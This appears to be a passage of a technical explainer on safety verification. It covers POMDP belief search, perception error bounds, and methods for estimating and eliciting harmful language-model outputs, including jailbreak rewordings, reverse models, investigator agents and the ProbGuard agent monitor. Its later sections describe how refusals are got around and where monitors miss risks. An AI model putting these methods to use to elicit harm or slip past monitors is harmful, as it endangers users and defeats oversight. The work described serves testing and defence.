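The remedy is to search over beliefs instead of states. In its simplest form, a belief is the set of states the agent could be in, given its past observations and actions. Let T(b, a) be all the states that can follow when the agent takes action a somewhere in the set b, and let Z(o) be the states that produce observation o. After taking action a and observing o, the agent has the new belief

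next(b, a, o) = T(b, a) ∩ Z(o).

A belief counts as a failure if it contains a failure state. Any other belief b joins the unsafe region if, for every permitted action a, at least one possible observation o leads to a belief that is already in the region. This rule is the same as the one for states, except that chance now determines what the agent observes as well as where the system goes.

If B and D are the only states that look alike, the two searches proceed as follows:

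| Round | Search over states | Search over beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | F | {F} |
| 1 | C, U | {C}, {U} |
| 2 | nothing new | {B, D} |
| 3 | | {A}, {S} |
| 4 | | nothing new |

Every action from the belief {B, D} may lead to {C}, so {B, D} joins the unsafe region in round 2. The beliefs {B} and {D} never join, because an agent that knows which state it is in can choose the right action. The unsafe region now correctly includes S.

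In *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information*, Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2007) define the predecessors of a set of beliefs as the beliefs from which the agent has an action that leads into the set, whatever the agent observes next. They prove that the agent can guarantee its objective in the original system exactly when it can do so in the system whose states are beliefs.

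A search over beliefs can also account for actions that only gather information, which make no difference in a search over states. Suppose the agent could stop in B or D and read a sign that identifies the state. Reading it leads from {B, D} to {B} or {D}, both of which are safe, so {B, D}, {A} and {S} also become safe.

An agent can use memory instead of the sign. If A led only to B, and the direct route from S led only to D, an agent that remembered whether it had passed through A would know where it was.

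### How many beliefs there are

A system with n states has 2^n − 1 non-empty sets of states. The eight states in the example give 255 sets, but only nine can occur as beliefs, because the agent never confuses states that look different. A group of k states that look alike contributes 2^k − 1 beliefs, so thirty such states give about a billion, and sixty give more than a billion billion.

The program does not have to store every belief. If an agent can stay safe knowing only that it is somewhere in a set, it can also stay safe when it knows more, so every smaller belief within that set is safe too. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore store only the largest safe sets and apply the predecessor operator directly to them. One set of thirty states can represent about a billion beliefs, but the number of largest safe sets can still be exponential. *Alpaga* (2009) presents a tool that uses this representation.

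### From sets to probabilities

A set of possible states is enough to decide whether the agent can rule out failure, but it doesn't include how likely each state is. Suppose a sensor tells B from D correctly 90% of the time. A reading can't rule out either state, so the set remains {B, D} and the situation still counts as unsafe. Yet an agent that trusts the sensor chooses wrongly only 10% of the time, which reduces the failure probability from 25% to 5%. If the agent takes three independent readings and goes with the majority, the failure probability is 1.4%.

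To capture this, a belief has to be a probability distribution. Let b(s) be the probability of being in state s. After action a and observation o, the probability of each state s′ that matches the observation is

b′(s′) = sum over s of b(s) p(s′ | s, a) / P(o | b, a),

where P(o | b, a) is the total probability of observing o. All other states get probability 0. The lowest failure probability that the agent can achieve from b is then

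v(b) = min over a, of the sum over o of P(o | b, a) v(b′).

Suppose an agent has no sensor and is in B with probability x and otherwise in D. Then "left" fails with probability 0.5(1 − x) and "right" fails with probability 0.5x. The safer action's failure probability is highest when x = 0.5, where it reaches 0.25.

Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger (2009), in *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes*, show that tracking only the set of possible states can also mislead about the chance of survival. In their example, the system moves from state 0 to state 1 or state 2, and all three look the same to the agent. State 2 is safe forever, while state 1 can lead to failure. However long the agent survives, the set of possible states stays {1, 2}, so failure remains possible. A search over sets would classify eventual failure as certain, although the agent survives forever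 if it enters state 2.

The drawback of using probabilities is that there are infinitely many distributions, even over two states. Only finitely many can arise within a given number of steps, but that number grows quickly. With two actions and ten possible observations, each belief has up to 20 successors, so there are up to 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, ten-step sequences.

### Which questions have an answer

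Computer scientists call these systems partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs. How hard they are to analyse depends heavily on the exact question:

| Question | Agent sees the state | Agent sees only observations |
|---|---|---|
| Can some policy reach failure? | graph search | the same graph search |
| Can some policy rule out failure? | linear time | EXPTIME-complete |
| Which policy is best over a limited number of steps? | P-complete | PSPACE-complete |
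| Can some policy keep the failure probability below a given limit forever? | polynomial time | undecidable |

Partial observation doesn't make the question in the top row harder. A policy that chooses its actions at random follows every possible path with some probability, whatever it sees, so it may take a path to failure if one exists. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger use this argument to reduce the problem to an ordinary graph search. The backward reachable set is therefore the same with or without full observation.

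Ruling out failure is EXPTIME-complete, which means that every algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. The difficulty comes entirely from the number of beliefs. Once the beliefs are treated as states, a safety check takes linear time, according to *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013). Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger prove that a safe policy may also need an exponential amount of memory, since it may have to track the agent's current belief.

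*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) shows that finding the policy with the lowest expected penalty over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete when the agent only partially observes the state. This result also covers the failure probability, which equals the expected penalty if failure has a penalty of 1 and everything else has a penalty of 0. A program can solve the problem with a moderate amount of memory by working through one sequence of actions and observations at a time, but all known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case.

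The question becomes undecidable when the number of steps is unlimited, so no algorithm can answer it correctly for every system. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) proves this for whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold, and extends the result to policies that must avoid certain states. *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs* (Chatterjee, Chmelik and Davies, 2015) notes that the corresponding problem for reaching a goal is also undecidable for any approximation.

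As a result, an algorithm can always determine, given enough time, whether some policy has a failure probability of exactly zero, but none can always determine whether some policy keeps that probability below one in a million. Individual systems can still be easy to check, such as the example with B and D, which takes a few lines of arithmetic.

### What solvers have managed

*Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) calls a belief winning if some policy starting from it reaches a goal with probability 1 and never enters a bad state. The paper compares two ways of finding winning beliefs, a problem that is also EXPTIME-complete.

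One method builds the whole system of belief sets, stored as decision diagrams, and searches it exhaustively. The other works backward from the goal in increments:

1. Run an ordinary backward search over states and discard those from which even an agent with full sight could not rule out a bad state.
2. Use a solver to look for a simple policy that reaches the goal from a belief not yet known to be winning.
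3. Add that belief to the winning region, together with a shortcut that stands for the policy just found.
4. Repeat, allowing new policies to use the shortcuts, until the solver finds nothing more.

The shortcuts give the agent memory where it needs it. In one example, three corridors in a maze look alike. Cheese lies at the south end of the middle corridor, and there are traps at the south ends of the outer two. An agent in an outer corridor has to go north, but a policy without memory would then also go north in the middle corridor and never reach the cheese. The solver first finds a policy that works from the corners at the north end of the outer corridors. After that, the agent only needs to go north once and take the shortcut.

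Junges and colleagues tested both methods on twelve grid worlds, on one laptop core with 6 gigabytes of memory and a 15-minute limit. The table shows six of them.

| Task | States | Belief sets | Incremental search | Exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles, 6 × 6 grid | 37 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 2 s | 6 s |
| Obstacles, 8 × 8 grid | 65 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 30 s | out of memory |
| Rover that must refuel | 270 | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ | 6 s | 219 s |
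| Collecting rocks, 4 × 4 grid | 331 | 3.5 × 10⁵ | 19 s | 400 s |
| Collecting rocks, 6 × 6 grid | 816 | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 753 s | out of time |
| Avoiding patrols, 7 × 7 grid | 13,021 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 745 s | out of time |

The incremental search finished on all twelve tasks and the exhaustive search on three. The number of belief sets poorly predicts a task's difficulty. The exhaustive search took 6 seconds for a billion sets in the obstacle task, but 400 seconds for 350,000 in the rock task. The obstacle task produces so many beliefs from so few states because the robot's starting position and movements are uncertain, and it notices only traps and the exit.

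The incremental search can miss winning beliefs, because some may require a policy with more memory than it considers. This error is safe, because every belief the search returns is winning. Junges and colleagues report that the incremental search found the complete winning region on their benchmarks, but the exhaustive search could confirm this within the limits on only three of them.

The region can serve as a shield, like the invariant set of Chou and colleagues. It depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities, so it remains valid despite errors in the noise model, as long as the model includes every possible transition.

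These sizes date from 2020, but they are small even allowing for their age. A 7 × 7 grid with a few patrols is far simpler than a road junction with hidden pedestrians.

### What the tester can see

A tester usually tests one particular policy, which is an easier problem. The agent may be unable to tell B from D, but the tester can read the simulator's full state and knows what the policy does in each. If the policy always goes left, ordinary backward search over states finds the backprojection set F, C, U, D, A and S. The tester doesn't need to search over beliefs, because the agent's ignorance affects the outcome only through its actions.

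This works as long as the state determines the action. A policy with memory may act differently on two visits to the same state. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger describe such a policy by two functions, one that maps the current memory and observation to the next action and one that updates the memory. The tester can therefore search backward as before, treating each pair (s, m) of a system state and a memory as a single state.

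In the version of the example where A leads only to B and the direct route from S leads only to D, the policy remembers whether it has passed through A. It goes left if it has and right if it hasn't. The search over pairs finds that the policy can fail from B if it does not remember A, and from D if it does. Neither pair can be reached by starting in S with an empty memory, so the policy is safe. A tester who left out the memory would have to allow for both actions in both states, and would wrongly conclude that the policy can fail from S.

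With m possible memories, the search has to cover up to m times as many states. Each bit of memory doubles m, so the search soon becomes impractical for recurrent neural networks, which carry a list of numbers from one step to the next. A small one with 64 numbers of 32 bits each has 2²⁰⁴⁸ possible memories, or about 10⁶¹⁶. A language model's conversation history also serves as memory, and it grows with every exchange.

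Methods for continuous systems can avoid listing these memories by treating each of the 64 numbers as an additional state variable, but the largest system that Akinwande and colleagues verified had six state variables. The program would also have to work out which earlier memories could have produced a given one, and the network's update function is no easier to reverse than its choice of action.

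A policy with a short description can still have a vast memory. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that even calculating the expected reward of a given small policy over a limited number of steps is complete for PP, a class between NP and PSPACE. One way around this is to replace the network's memory with a small number of values. This makes the search manageable, but the result applies only to the simplified policy, so the agent has to use that policy too. Junges and colleagues also point to research by Carr and others on verifying recurrent policies in partially observable systems.

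### Controllers that act on camera images

When a controller relies on a camera, finding the states from which it steers into an obstacle requires knowing which image the camera would produce in each state. Nobody has an exact formula for this. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) discuss two substitutes. Physical models of cameras and laser scanners are simple enough to analyse but miss effects such as stray reflections. Neural networks that generate images can reproduce more of these effects, but analysing them pixel by pixel is hard to scale, and it is uncertain how well their images represent the real world.

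Geng and colleagues avoid modelling images at all. In their systems, one neural network estimates a few useful quantities from the image, such as the car's position, and a separate controller acts on the estimate. They write the estimate as

y = g(x) + v,

where g(x) is the true value in state x and v is the perception error. A safety analysis then only needs a bound on v. They point out that earlier work used Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to find failures of vision-based controllers, but with a noise bound chosen by hand, which rules out a formal guarantee.

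The bound comes from conformal prediction. In the simplest case, the analyst measures N errors, sorts them from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 measurements and α = 5%, the bound is the 95th smallest error, and a new error from the same source has at least a 95% probability of staying within it.

Covering a whole run is harder because the error has to stay within its bound at every step. The crude solution is to divide α, the allowed probability of exceeding the bound, equally among the steps. For 95% confidence over 50 steps, each step needs 99.9% confidence, which requires at least 999 recorded runs and produces very loose bounds. Newer methods set a different bound for each step. Geng and colleagues argue that the error often depends more on the state than on the time, for example because images blur at high speed.

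At 20 m/s, the braking car needs 25 m to stop. Suppose it brakes fully, without delay, once its camera estimates that the obstacle is 30 m away or closer. The estimate can be wrong by up to 6 m when the obstacle is more than 40 m away, but by at most 4 m at shorter distances. A single error bound for all states has to be 6 m, so the analysis must allow for the car starting to brake at 24 m and crashing. With a separate bound for short distances, the car starts braking at 26 m at the latest and is provably safe.

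Geng and colleagues divide the state space into regions with tight bounds, using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidate solutions. They then calculate forward to find which states the system can reach. If the set of possible states covers several regions, the calculation splits into branches, and the program merges branches that overlap. Merging makes the result less precise but keeps the number of branches manageable.

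The method was tested on a simulated car that must climb out of a valley using camera images, and on a one-tenth-scale racing car with a laser scanner. In both cases, the computed sets were significantly smaller than those obtained with time-dependent bounds.

The guarantee holds only for runs that resemble the recorded ones, and even then a 95% guarantee allows the errors to exceed their bounds in one run out of 20.

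In principle, a backward search could use the same bounds by treating the perception error as a disturbance. But the search would start next to the failure states, where a reasonably good controller seldom goes, so the analyst would have the fewest recorded images there.

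## Language models and tool-using agents

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, usually tens of thousands of them, and a sampling program picks one. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, because these determine the probabilities.

In such a system, stepping back is trivial because the only predecessor of a text is the same text without its last token. In the seven-state example, the routes from S and A merged in B, but here two different texts never become the same text when one token is added to each. The states therefore form a tree with the prompt at its root, and a tester who has a harmful answer of 200 tokens can list every state that led to it by deleting tokens one at a time from the end.

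A set of dangerous states is of little use for language models. They normally give every token a probability above zero, so unless the sampling program excludes unlikely tokens, a harmful ending can follow any beginning. The backprojection set then contains every unfinished text, much as it contained nearly every state for the truck with unlimited sensor noise. Testers therefore estimate how likely a harmful ending is from each partial answer, or look for prompts that lead to a given output.

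### Harm probabilities on a tree of continuations

In principle, the backward recursion for failure probabilities answers the first question, but there are too many possible texts to compute it in practice. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a prompt has 2.5 billion continuations of two tokens and about 4 × 10³⁷ of eight tokens.

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, reduced the tree by keeping only likely tokens. After each partial text, their program takes tokens from most to least likely until their probabilities add up to a threshold α or it has k tokens. It assigns the remaining probability to a single end state and doesn't examine what might follow the excluded tokens.

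Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, apply this idea to harmful requests. Their bounded continuation analysis has three steps:

1. Build the tree forward from the prompt to a depth of L tokens, using the limits α and k.
2. Let a second language model judge the text at each end of the tree, with 1 for harmful and 0 for safe.
3. Apply the backward recursion from the ends to give every partial text a value, counting "rest" as 0.

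The value at the prompt is the probability of a harmful ending within the tree. Adding up the probabilities of all the harmful endings would give the same total, but the backward calculation also gives a value for every partial text. It is fast because it visits each state only once. The first step takes most of the computation because it runs the model on every partial text. Kapoor and colleagues process all texts of the same length together, so a tree eight tokens deep needs only eight rounds.

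In a made-up example with two tokens kept at each step, the calculation looks like this:

| Text so far | Next token | Harmful probability |
|---|---|---|
| "I" | "can't" (0.90, safe), "can" (0.08, harmful), rest (0.02) | 0.08 |
| "Sure" | a comma (0.60, harmful), "but" (0.30, safe), rest (0.10) | 0.60 |
| nothing yet | "I" (0.70), "Sure" (0.25), rest (0.05) | 0.70 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.206 |

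Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, produces "I can't". A tester who looks only at this answer sees a refusal, although at least a fifth of sampled answers would be harmful. Nearly three quarters of the probability of a harmful answer passes through "Sure".

### Four models that refused every request

Kapoor and colleagues used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and four open models. They set α to 99%, k to 2 and L to 8, so each tree had at most 256 ends. They repeated the analysis with 18 known ways of rewording a request to get around refusals, and took the highest probability any of them produced.

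| Model | Harmful answers under greedy decoding | Harmful probability, original requests | Harmful probability, worst rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0% | 0.004 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 0.004 | 0.907 |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 0.211 | 0.782 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.002 | 0.144 |

All four models look equally safe under greedy decoding, but Mistral's probability of harmful output is about 100 times Llama's. The ranking also depends on how the requests are worded. Mistral has by far the highest probability on the original requests, but the two Qwen models exceed it on the reworded ones.

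Ordinary sampling would also have found Mistral's harmful answers. If the probability of a harmful answer to a request is 0.211, a tester needs 13 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one. At 0.002, the tester would need about 1,500. The result therefore mainly shows that a model shouldn't be judged by a single greedy answer. The tree saves the most sampling when harmful answers are rare, but that is also when the branches it leaves out matter most.

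To check the probabilities against real answers, Kapoor and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of 540 prompts, made up of 30 of the requests in all 18 rewordings. A different judge than the one used on the trees labelled these answers. Prompts with a higher harmful probability in the tree tended to produce more harmful answers, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.73 depending on the model. For each request, choosing the rewording with the highest harmful probability produced 2.6 to 7.4 times as many harmful answers as choosing one at random.

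The sampled answers also show how a success rate can hide differences between models. Kapoor and colleagues counted a request as a success for the attacker if any rewording produced a harmful answer. By this measure, the attacker succeeded on 100% of the requests against three of the models and on 76.7% against Llama. But each model had 1,800 chances per request to give a harmful answer. By the 3/p rule, the attacker would still succeed on about 95% of the requests against a model that gave a harmful answer only once in 600 tries.

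The tree's values can also guide an automated search for prompts that cause failures. In 120 runs per model, a search guided by these values and one guided by a judge's ratings found partly different failures. On Llama, for example, the judge-guided search succeeded in 57% of runs, and at least one of the two searches succeeded in 78%, though some of this gain may come from searching twice. The values worked poorly for choosing which prompt to report. On a version of Llama trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, 73% of the tree-guided searches found a prompt that caused a failure, but only 32% reported one when the tree's values were also used to choose the final prompt.

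One likely reason is that the tree covers only the first eight tokens, or roughly six English words. At that length, the judge can detect whether an answer starts by complying, but not whether the rest will be harmful, because an answer can begin helpfully and then turn into a refusal.

### What the cut-off branches hide

The probability of harm in the tree is a lower bound, because everything in "rest" counts as safe. Counting all of "rest" as harmful gives an upper bound. In the made-up example, "rest" totals 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.089, so the true probability of harm lies between 0.206 and 0.295.

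The range widens quickly with the length of the text. If the program keeps at least a fraction α of the probability at every step, the tree after L tokens contains at least α^L of the total. Keeping 90% per token for 20 tokens guarantees only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The other 88% could be all safe, all harmful or a mix.

With the settings of Kapoor and colleagues, the formula guarantees that the tree contains at least 0.99⁸, or 92%, of the total probability. They point out that this guarantee fails if the limit k stops the program before it reaches 99%, which happens at any step where two tokens are not enough. Gross and colleagues found that Google's Gemma models needed three tokens on average to reach even 90% on ordinary prompts, though refusals may be more predictable. If the two most likely tokens had a combined probability of 90% at each step, the tree would contain only 43% of the total,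 and a harmful probability of 0.2% in the tree would be compatible with a true value of up to 57%. Comparing models therefore requires reporting how much of the probability each tree left out.

Results from Gross and colleagues show such a loss. They calculated how likely Gemma 2B was to use a male term when continuing "The player won because". The probability was 0.5% with two tokens, α = 0.9 and practically no limit on the number of branches, but 0.2% with five tokens, α = 0.8 and at most 15 branches. Any text that contains a male term within two tokens also contains one within five, so the true five-token probability must be at least 0.5%, and the longer tree missed more than half of it.

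Keeping more branches soon takes a lot of computation. For Mistral 7B, the same five-token settings produced a tree of about 255,000 states, which took over six hours to build and another seven to check. Kapoor and colleagues' faster implementation needs fewer rounds of computation, but the number of states can still grow as k^L.

The program also discards unlikely branches, whether or not they are safe. If a first token with probability 0.5% always led to a harmful answer, a tree that kept 99% of the probability could miss all of those answers. A model that received the request a million times would then give about 5,000 of them.

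### Predicting harm from internal states

Another approach is to learn the value of a state from examples, so that a program can look it up while the model is writing. In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, Karnik and Bansal (2025) adapt the value functions of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability for this purpose.

The model's exact internal state is a store of numbers that grows with every token. Karnik and Bansal replace it with the list of numbers that one layer of the network computes for the latest token, written z. They measure safety with a program trained on about 58 million tweets to recognise offensive language. If c is the probability it gives that the text so far is offensive, then

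ℓ = 0.5 − c,

which is negative for offensive text, just as the signed distance was negative inside the failure set. The value of a state is the lowest ℓ from that point to the end of the answer. A negative value means that the text is already offensive or will become so.

They assume greedy decoding, so each state has only one successor. In their main method, a neural network learns the recursion

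V(zₜ) = min{ ℓ(zₜ), V(zₜ₊₁) },

with a discount factor to stabilise the training. A simpler version learns only whether the finished answer is offensive. Neither version includes an opponent or a choice of actions, so the network estimates the backprojection set of the model under greedy decoding, not the unsafe region.

Karnik and Bansal tested five open models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. On Llama 2 7B, the main method flagged 98.5% of the answers that became offensive and passed 75% of the safe ones. The simpler version flagged 96% and passed 84%. Of two earlier methods, one flagged nearly everything and the other nearly nothing. Averaged over the test sets, the main method first flagged offensive answers after 7 to 12 tokens, depending on the model. Karnik and Bansal report that this was 7 to 10 tokens before the offensive text.

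The alarms are less reliable than these rates suggest, because most answers are safe. Between 4% and 14% of Llama 2's answers were offensive, depending on the test set. If 100 out of 1,000 answers are offensive, the main method flags about 98 of them and 225 safe ones, so about seven out of ten alarms are false.

The value function can also steer the model. When the value falls below a threshold, the program tries small random changes to z and uses the one with the highest value. On prompts that had led to offensive answers, this made 54% to 85% of the answers inoffensive, compared with 12% to 48% for the earlier methods, and was usually faster. But the answers became less coherent, and some of the published examples make little sense. The test also used the classifier that had trained the value function, so it could not detect cases where the steering exploited the classifier's mistakes.

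If V were exact, a negative value would prove that the answer will be classed as offensive. A learned V can't prove anything about the answer, because the network can be wrong in either direction, and nobody has a bound on its error. For example, it raises false alarms on safe answers. CARe proves such bounds for small systems, but here it would have to search every possible combination of the thousands of numbers in z.

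Even a perfect function of z might not be enough, because the model also uses what it stored for earlier tokens. Two texts can produce similar numbers for their latest token and still continue differently. This is the hidden-state problem again, except that here the missing information is available and the method omits it to save computation. A value function for greedy decoding also doesn't account for the other answers that sampling can produce. Many of these can be harmful even when the greedy answer is safe, as happened with Mistral.

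The guarantee would in any case cover only offensive language. A polite answer with dangerous advice could have a high ℓ throughout, and Karnik and Bansal list misinformation and encouragement of self-harm among the problems their experiments do not cover.

### Searching for prompts from outputs

The tree has only one predecessor for each text because it starts from a fixed prompt. Once the tester asks which prompts could have produced an answer, there are again many possibilities. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a prompt x given an output y is

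p(x | y) = p(x) p(y | x) / p(y).

A language model gives p(y | x), the probability of output y after prompt x. The hard part is finding the few prompts that make this probability high, since there are too many prompts to list.

A reverse language model learns to predict each token from the tokens that come after it, so it can start with an ending and write what might have come before. *BayesPrompt* (2026) explains that a reverse model is a separate network trained on reversed text, not the ordinary model run backward. It therefore learns which beginnings usually precede an ending in its training data, and these may not be the ones that make the tested model produce that ending.

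*Eliciting Language Model Behaviors Using Reverse Language Models* (Pfau, Infanger and colleagues, 2023) combined backward and forward prediction. A reverse model with 160 million parameters proposed beginnings for a toxic statement, and a search kept the ones after which an ordinary model was most likely to produce that statement. On a model of the same size, this worked better than GCG, the leading method at the time, which uses the model's gradients to adjust prompts. The prompts also transferred better to Llama 2. Pfau and colleagues call reverse prediction inherently difficult, but their prompts read as natural language.

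Reverse models, which write text backward, also need their own safeguards, because safety training for ordinary models does not carry over to them. *LEDOM* (2025), a later reverse model, produced harmful text in a case that would have triggered an ordinary model's safeguards.

Recovering the prompt that somebody actually used is a different problem. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) showed that a model's next-token probabilities contain enough information to do this in many cases, even if the prompt is hidden from the user. For safety testing, any realistic prompt that causes the failure is usually enough.

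### Investigator agents

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained language models to find prompts that elicit a given behavior from a target model. Answers are easy to generate from prompts, so they ran the target model on a large collection of prompts, recorded its answers, and trained a second model, the investigator, to predict each prompt from its answer.

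After the first stage, the investigator's prompts were on the right topic but seldom produced the exact output. In the second stage, it wrote several prompts for each output, and the training favoured those that made the target more likely to produce that output. This worked better, but the investigator tended to settle on one uninformative approach. A third stage repeated the training several times, each time penalising prompts similar to those from earlier rounds.

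The training objective makes the connection to Bayes' rule explicit. If q(x | y) is the probability that the investigator writes prompt x for output y, the objective is the average of

log p(y | x) − β₁ log q(x | y) + β₂ log p(x)

over the prompts it writes. The first term rewards prompts that produce the output, the second rewards variety and the third rewards fluent text. If β₁ and β₂ are both 1, the average equals log p(y) minus a measure of how far q(x | y) is from p(x | y). It is therefore highest when the investigator writes each prompt with exactly the probability that Bayes' rule gives.

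Even then, the result would not show which prompts cause most failures in use, because p(x) is the probability that the target model gives to the prompt as text, not how often people type it. As with the predecessors of B, tracing failures to their usual sources requires knowing how often each source occurs. In their experiment on web text, Li and colleagues also set β₁ to 0.6 and β₂ to 0.1, which puts more weight on producing the output than Bayes' rule would.

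The investigator got Llama 3.1 8B to comply with all 50 harmful requests, using 25 candidate prompts for each, according to an automated grader known to produce some false positives. The same prompts worked on 98% of the requests for the larger Llama 3.3 70B, up to 28% for GPT-4o and 26% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Success on GPT-4o and Claude depended heavily on the investigator's training data. The first stage of training had used real conversations, which may include attacks written by people. When Li and colleagues used only machine-written conversations, success remained at 100% on Llama 3.1 8B but fell to at most 8% on GPT-4o and 0% on Claude. All of these models are now several generations old.

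The investigators can also start from a description of the failure instead of an exact output. They work backward in two steps, writing an answer that fits the description and then a prompt that leads to that answer. Searching for the prompt in a single step worked much worse. With the two-step method, they got Llama 3.1 8B to repeat a specified false belief in 85% of 3,600 cases.

Like the guessed accelerations in Koschi and colleagues' tree, each proposed prompt is a guess until the tester runs it on the target model. If the run produces the failure, that proves the failure can occur. A search that finds no such prompt doesn't rule the failure out, because the investigator tries only a tiny fraction of all prompts.

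### Agents that act on an environment

An agent with tools also changes things outside its text, such as files, bank accounts or kitchen appliances. Many different conversations can end with the same file deleted, so an environment state can again have many predecessors. The environment state and the full conversation together would make a complete state, but the same combination would hardly ever occur twice, so a program could not find out what usually happens next by counting.

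*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) merges states that have the same answers to a few yes-or-no questions. In one example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The questions are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether the time limit has passed. Three such questions give at most eight merged states, whatever the robot has said or done before.

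ProbGuard then works as follows:

1. Record runs of the agent and translate each into a sequence of merged states.
2. Count how often each state follows each other state, and turn the counts into probabilities. For example, the stove was off and the robot in the kitchen 184 times, and the stove came on next in 31 of them, which gives 16.8%.
3. Calculate the probability of staying safe from each merged state.
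4. While the agent is running, look up the probability for its current state and intervene if it is below a threshold θ.

The program can either stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt and let it choose again. The program doesn't depend on how the agent makes its decisions, so it also works for software other than language models.

Wang and colleagues tested it on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o mini, using 30 recorded runs for each task.

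| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting prevented 94% of the unsafe runs but also 82% of the completed tasks. Warnings were a better compromise, preventing 65% of the unsafe runs and 20% of the completions. They reduced the number of unsafe runs per 100 completed tasks from 68 to 29. The two strictest stopping rules achieved about the same ratio, but the agent completed far fewer tasks under them.

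A second test used Apollo, driving software that combines neural networks with hand-written rules but contains no language model. The table shows how long before a collision the monitor raised an alarm in two scenarios, and how often it raised one on safe drives.

| Threshold θ | First collision | Second collision | False alarms on safe drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.34 s | 12.57 s | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.76 s | 23.02 s | 75% |
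| 0.7 | 23.87 s | 38.66 s | 100% |

The longest warnings come from a threshold at which the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe drive, so they are weak evidence that it can predict collisions. At the threshold with no false alarms, the monitor warned of the first collision about a third of a second before it happened. At 20 m/s, a car travels about 7 m in that time, far less than the 25 m it needs to stop.

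Checking the probabilities takes little time. In the household tasks, the program calculated them once for all states and then needed less than 50 milliseconds per decision with up to 32 merged states. In the driving tests, each check took about 100 milliseconds.

### What merged states conceal

A merged state has a single probability of staying safe, which is an average over all the histories that lead to it. Suppose the household robot is outside the kitchen with the stove on. In nine cases out of ten it has gone to fetch a plate, and it stays away too long only 1% of the time. In the tenth case it has started a long errand, and it stays away too long half the time. If the program doesn't ask what the robot is doing, it calculates a risk of

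0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 5.9%.

With θ = 0.9, the monitor intervenes only when the risk exceeds 10%. It therefore never intervenes when the robot leaves on a long errand, even though half of these trips end in a violation.

The average also depends on how often each history occurs. In a home where half the trips are long errands, the risk in the merged state rises to 25.5%, although the robot behaves as before in each situation. A chain learned in the first home would still give 5.9%.

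Adding the question "Is the robot on a long errand?" would solve the problem, if the designer thought of it. But each new question can double the number of states, which leaves fewer observations for each state. In the household tasks, Wang and colleagues add 1 to the count of every possible transition so that missing observations don't produce probabilities of zero. If a state appears only four times in the data and three states could follow it, an unsafe state that never followed it still gets a probability of 1/(4 + 3), or 14%. With θ = 0.9, this alone triggers an alarm. They left out this correction in the driving tests, so a transition that never occurred in the recorded runs has a probability of zero, like the missing mistakes in the TaxiNet data.

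Wang and colleagues also give a formal bound on the error of the learned probabilities, but it requires far more data than they collected. Each household task would need between 530 and about 100,000 recorded runs to keep the error within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. The driving scenarios would need between 185 and 1,016 runs for a weaker guarantee. With 30 runs, neither guarantee applies. More runs would not correct the mistake in the errand example, because the bound assumes that the merged state contains everything relevant to what happens next.

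The program's predictions may be wrong after a warning, because it learned its probabilities from runs without warnings and doesn't update them during use. For example, a warning may make the robot much more likely to return to the kitchen, but the program won't account for this.
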